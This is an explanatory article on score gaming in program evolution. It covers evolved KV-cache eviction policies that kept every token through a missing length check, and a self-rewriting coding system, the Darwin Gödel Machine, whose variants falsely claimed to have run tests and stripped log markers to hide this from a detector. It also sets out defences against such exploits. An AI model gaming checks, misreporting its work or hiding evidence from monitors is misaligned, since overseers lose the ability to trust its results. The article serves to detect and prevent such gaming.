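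The loophole model suggests why a score needs repeated repairs. If the score has a second loophole as common as the first, a run of the same length still has a 0.55 chance of finding it after the first is repaired. If the second is a tenth as common, the chance falls to 0.08. Each repair removes the easiest remaining loophole to find, so repairs should become less frequent, but a much longer run can find rarer loopholes that also need repair.

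### A missing length check

The best recent record of gaming in program evolution comes from *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026). A language model reading a long text stores data about every token in a *key-value cache*. The cache can grow larger than the model itself, so engineers write *eviction policies*, rules for choosing which tokens to discard. Poudel, Wu and colleagues evolved such policies with OpenEvolve and scored them on RULER, a benchmark of finding information in long texts.

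One experiment consisted of four runs of 500 program proposals each, starting from a weak family of policies. To help the search reach a better family, these runs used higher diversity settings than an earlier run, with nine or twelve islands instead of three and 400 or 600 programs instead of 200. In three of the runs, the language model's edits were also more random. None of the four reached the better family.

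Two policies scored 95.6 while supposedly discarding 88% of the tokens, compared with 95.7 for the model with its full cache. Poudel and colleagues found that both policies kept every token. The original code sorted the tokens by importance and returned the last k. The altered code was missing the few characters that selected the last k, so it returned the whole list, and the evaluator never checked the list's length.

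With the missing characters restored, the same two programs, which had looked equally good, scored 68.2 and 27.0. The best policy the project found scored 84.6. Once a program keeps every token, its ranking of tokens no longer affects its score, so selection stops preserving a good ranking. The program's descendants can then get worse at ranking tokens without their scores falling.

Two of the four runs were gamed, which suggests that roughly one proposal in 700 hit the loophole, about 14 times the rate in the invented model. With only four runs, this estimate could be off by a factor of several, but the loophole takes only a slip of a few characters, which is an easy mutation for a language model to make. The earlier run with lower diversity settings was not gamed, but one run is too few to show that the raised settings made gaming more likely.

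In a later run of 1,500 proposals, the leading program at proposal 1,073 used the same three signals as the project's best policy and scored 90.7 when discarding 83% of tokens, close to that policy's 91.2. At proposal 1,264, a program scoring 95.6 replaced it. The same characters were missing again, this time from a function that the file marked as off limits. Poudel and colleagues report the program from proposal 1,073 as the run's result, because the later program got its score by breaking an unenforced rule and not from a real eviction policy. It is unclear from their account how the later program passed, since they say that this run's rules already required the right number of tokens.

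### When a program can reach its own checker

A more serious problem is that a solution that games the score can corrupt other members' scores as well as its own. In the program-repair experiment, after one program deleted the target files, the faulty test gave perfect scores to that program and all its peers, so the population filled with top-scoring programs that still did not work.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar case in a coding system that rewrites its own program and keeps an archive of variants. Some variants falsely claimed to have run tests. The team made a score for reducing such claims, which relied on special markers in the logs to detect them. One variant got a perfect score by removing the markers from the logs, against its instructions, which hid the false claims from the detector without stopping them. This is a single case, but the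 team noticed it because they could inspect each variant's code and its changes.

### Whether evolution strategies game less

An *evolution strategy* keeps one set of weights. At each step, it makes many copies of them with random noise added, scores the copies, and moves the weights towards the ones that scored well. This raises the average score of weights near the current ones. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used this method to fine-tune language models with billions of weights and claims that it leads to less reward gaming than reinforcement learning.

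The main evidence is a test that rewarded answers only for being short. Reinforcement learning sometimes produced very short nonsense unless a penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour. The evolution strategy kept giving sensible answers without that penalty. The team attributes this to the evolution strategy optimizing a distribution of solutions, which makes loopholes in the reward harder to exploit than when optimizing a single solution.

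An evolution strategy could avoid a gamed solution if small changes usually break it, because the strategy favors solutions whose altered copies score well on average. Suppose a gamed solution scores 100, but only 30% of its altered copies still score 100 and the rest score 40, so the copies average 58. The evolution strategy would then move toward a genuine solution whose copies average 75, while a rule that copies the single top scorer would select the gamed one. If 95% of the gamed solution's copies still scored 100, their average would be 97 and the evolution strategy would move toward the gamed solution too.

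The protection therefore depends on loopholes being fragile, and many are not. In the earlier walker example, mutated copies kept the topple intact 90% of the time but the walk only 36%. If broken copies score nothing, averaging cuts the toppler's score by a tenth and the walker's by almost two thirds, so it favors gaming. As a direct counterexample, the collection by Lehman and colleagues includes an evolution strategy that exploited a bug in the Atari game Q*bert.

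The claim is plausible for the narrow case tested, but a test with one length-based reward cannot show that it holds in general. The test also provides little evidence about PBT or program evolution, because both copy individual winners, so a single altered copy that finds a loophole is enough for the exploit to spread.

### Rejecting invalid solutions

The simplest check is a list of conditions that every valid solution must meet. A program that fails one should get no score, because a penalty may be too small. With a ten-point penalty for keeping too many tokens, the gamed policies would still have scored 85.6, above the best genuine policy's 84.6. Poudel and colleagues now check at every stage of scoring that the number of tokens is right, that none appears twice and that all are in range. They treat any output that fails a check as invalid, whatever its accuracy.

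*Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses similar rules to test three program-evolution systems on ten problems in computer systems. A policy for running jobs on cheap cloud machines counts as valid only if every job meets its deadline. A program that reorders a table must not change which rows and fields the table contains. Of the three systems, ShinkaEvolve lets only correct programs evolve, while OpenEvolve has no built-in check for correctness, so its users have to write one.

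Conditions cover only faults someone has thought of. One search in the collection by Lehman and colleagues produced a lens system that met every formal requirement and was twice as good as earlier ones, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Another found layouts of underground rock that scored very well on a standard measure in geophysics, but an expert rejected them at a glance. Before the run, the designer can ask such an expert what would make a solution absurd and turn the answers into conditions.

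### Held-out scoring and its blind spot

Held-out scoring tests the winner on cases the search never used. For the cloud-machine problem, Cheng and colleagues searched on 30% of the recorded traces and reported results on the full set. They also found that searching on a single pattern of machine availability produced worse policies, so varied test cases help during the search as well as at the end.

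Savings measured on the full set overstate how well a policy works on new cases, because the full set includes the 30% of traces used in the search. If a policy saved 10% on those traces and 4% on the others, its savings on the full set would be 5.8%. Reporting results on the other 70% separately avoids this.

Testing on new cases reveals solutions that fit quirks of the old ones, such as networks that ate every second item and would fail if the order changed. But new cases don't reveal faults in the scorer itself. The search used only small samples of RULER, yet the policies that kept every token scored 95.6 on all of it, because keeping everything works on any text. To find such faults, the designer needs a second measurement whose result could conflict with the score, such as the number of tokens kept, the memory used or a recording of the behaviour.

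### Reading the winner

The two-metre topple, the falling pole and the missing characters all become obvious once someone inspects the solutions. Designers can inspect evolved programs by reading the code. Cheng and colleagues say that they readily understood the generated solutions in all their case studies, partly because the evolving part of a system is often small. Neural network weights are hard to interpret, so designers watch recordings of the networks' behaviour instead. They can also check which inputs a network uses, which is how researchers noticed that the networks "learning" about poison ignored most of what they sensed.

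Reading 8,000 programs is impractical, but reading every one that set a new record is usually feasible, and any gamed solution that leads the population will be among them. If scores were independent random draws, only about ten of the 8,000 would set a record. A search that improves steadily produces more.

Some records deserve suspicion at once:

- **A score at or near a known limit.** A policy that discards most of the cache should not match a model that keeps all of it.
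- **Success that comes too easily.** Robert Feldt evolved controllers to brake landing aircraft and got near-perfect ones almost immediately. They produced forces so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded zero.
- **Many perfect scores at once.** In the program-repair experiment, these were the first sign that the target files had gone.

A sudden jump in score can also be genuine, as in MadEvolve after about 600 generations, so it justifies reading the program but not rejecting it.

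### Limiting what the search may edit

Cheng and colleagues recommend restricting edits to prevent reward hacking, because a program can't disable a check that it can't change. They also say from experience, without a controlled comparison, that separate prompt sections for the problem, the evaluation criteria and the context were crucial to preventing programs from gaming the evaluator. A narrow interface also helped in their data-transfer problem, because the language model wasted attempts on irrelevant details when the prompt exposed the simulator's internals.

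The system has to enforce the restriction. In the run that lost its best program, markers in the file showed which region could be edited, but the default prompt never mentioned them, and OpenEvolve accepted edits outside that region. Poudel and colleagues propose rejecting such edits, stating the rule in the prompt and testing for outputs that keep everything. They had drafted a stricter version but used it for none of their reported results, so its benefit is untested.

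This problem is worse in systems that accept complete rewrites of a file, because a rewrite can change any line. For both small edits and rewrites, the evaluator can take only the permitted function from each candidate and insert it into a clean copy of everything else. The candidate should also run in a separate process that cannot write to the target files, the logs or the scorer. Otherwise, the permitted function could delete the answers when it runs.

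Tighter limits can exclude good solutions as well as gamed ones. The designer can widen the permitted region one function at a time and add a check for each new part.

### Correcting the evaluator with real outcomes

Sometimes the score is a quick prediction, used because the real test takes hours or days. A fixed predictor becomes less reliable as the search moves away from the examples it learned from. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Janus* with a protein that glows green. They trained a predictor on sequences close to the natural one and ran a search guided by its scores. As the search moved away from those sequences, the predicted score rose to about 5.6 while the measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

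Their system, also called Janus, evolves the predictors alongside the programs:

1. A language model writes new candidate programs, using only parents that have passed the real test.
2. Several predictors, which are also programs written by a language model, score each candidate and put it in a waiting pool.
3. At intervals, the system sends a candidate to the real test, favouring those with a high, uncertain or unusual prediction. It also sends some candidates without ranking them, so that an error shared by all the predictors can't exclude one kind of program for ever.
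4. A candidate joins the population only if the real test finds it valid. Its real result replaces the prediction.
5. After each batch of real results, the system refits the predictors, keeps those that best pick out the top programs, and scores the waiting candidates again.

The fourth step matters most for preventing gaming, because a program that only fools the predictor never becomes a parent. In the loophole model, if a second test independently catches each gamed solution nine times in ten, loopholes get through at a tenth of the original rate. The chance of one entering an 8,000-copy run then falls from 0.55 to 0.08. If the second test has the same flaw as the first, it catches none of the gamed solutions.

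Liu and colleagues tested Janus on battery charging, network queues, an optical device, reactor control, and the stocking and delivery of perishable goods, with three runs per method. Compared with a method that gave every program the real test, Janus reached 99% of the final improvement with 59.1% fewer real tests on average. The reduction in tests ranged from 16.7% on the optical device to 82.8% on perishable goods. On the optical device, switching off the evolution of predictors reduced the final improvement by 34%, and using one predictor instead of several reduced it by 48%. On network queues, the same changes reduced it by 13% and 15%.

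These results are good evidence that corrected predictors reduce the number of resource-intensive tests needed, but weaker evidence about gaming, because Janus never ran on the protein problem and none of the five comparisons counted gamed solutions. Because the "real" tests in the five tasks are also simulations, a program that exploits a fault in the battery simulator would pass the fourth step, so someone still has to check a few winning programs on physical equipment.

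### Re-scoring the archive after a fix

Closing a loophole doesn't change the scores already stored. If a database still lists a gamed program at 95.6, that program stays ranked first, keeps being chosen as a parent, and keeps genuine programs out of its cell. The designer should stop the run, fix the evaluator, confirm that the known gamed program now fails, and rescore every stored program and saved checkpoint before copying resumes. The gamed program is worth keeping outside the population as a permanent test, because a later change to the evaluator could reopen the loophole.

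The time needed to apply a fix depends on what it changes. If the fix only adds a condition, valid programs keep their scores, and checking the condition may take seconds per program. If it changes the score itself, the designer has to rerun every test. In the experiments by Poudel and colleagues, the fuller stage of testing took about 300 to 450 seconds per program, so rescoring 600 programs would take two to three days on one machine. Their 1,500-proposal run took about three weeks.

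Some gamed programs are worth repairing, such as the one that scored 68.2, but the one that scored 27.0 was not. It is usually safer to return to the last checkpoint before the first gamed program appeared. This requires a family tree of the programs as well as their scores, because a descendant may carry the loophole without ranking at the top.

The walking machines show why an early checkpoint matters. Suppose the designer notices the topplers after the third selection, when the population has 24 hoppers, eight topplers and no walkers. Giving no score to a machine that is lying down at the end removes the topplers but leaves only hoppers. A checkpoint from the second selection still has five walkers. Even under the new rule, the hoppers would eliminate those walkers in two more selections if there were no training in between, so the designer also has to lengthen the selection interval or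 move the walkers to their own island before restarting.
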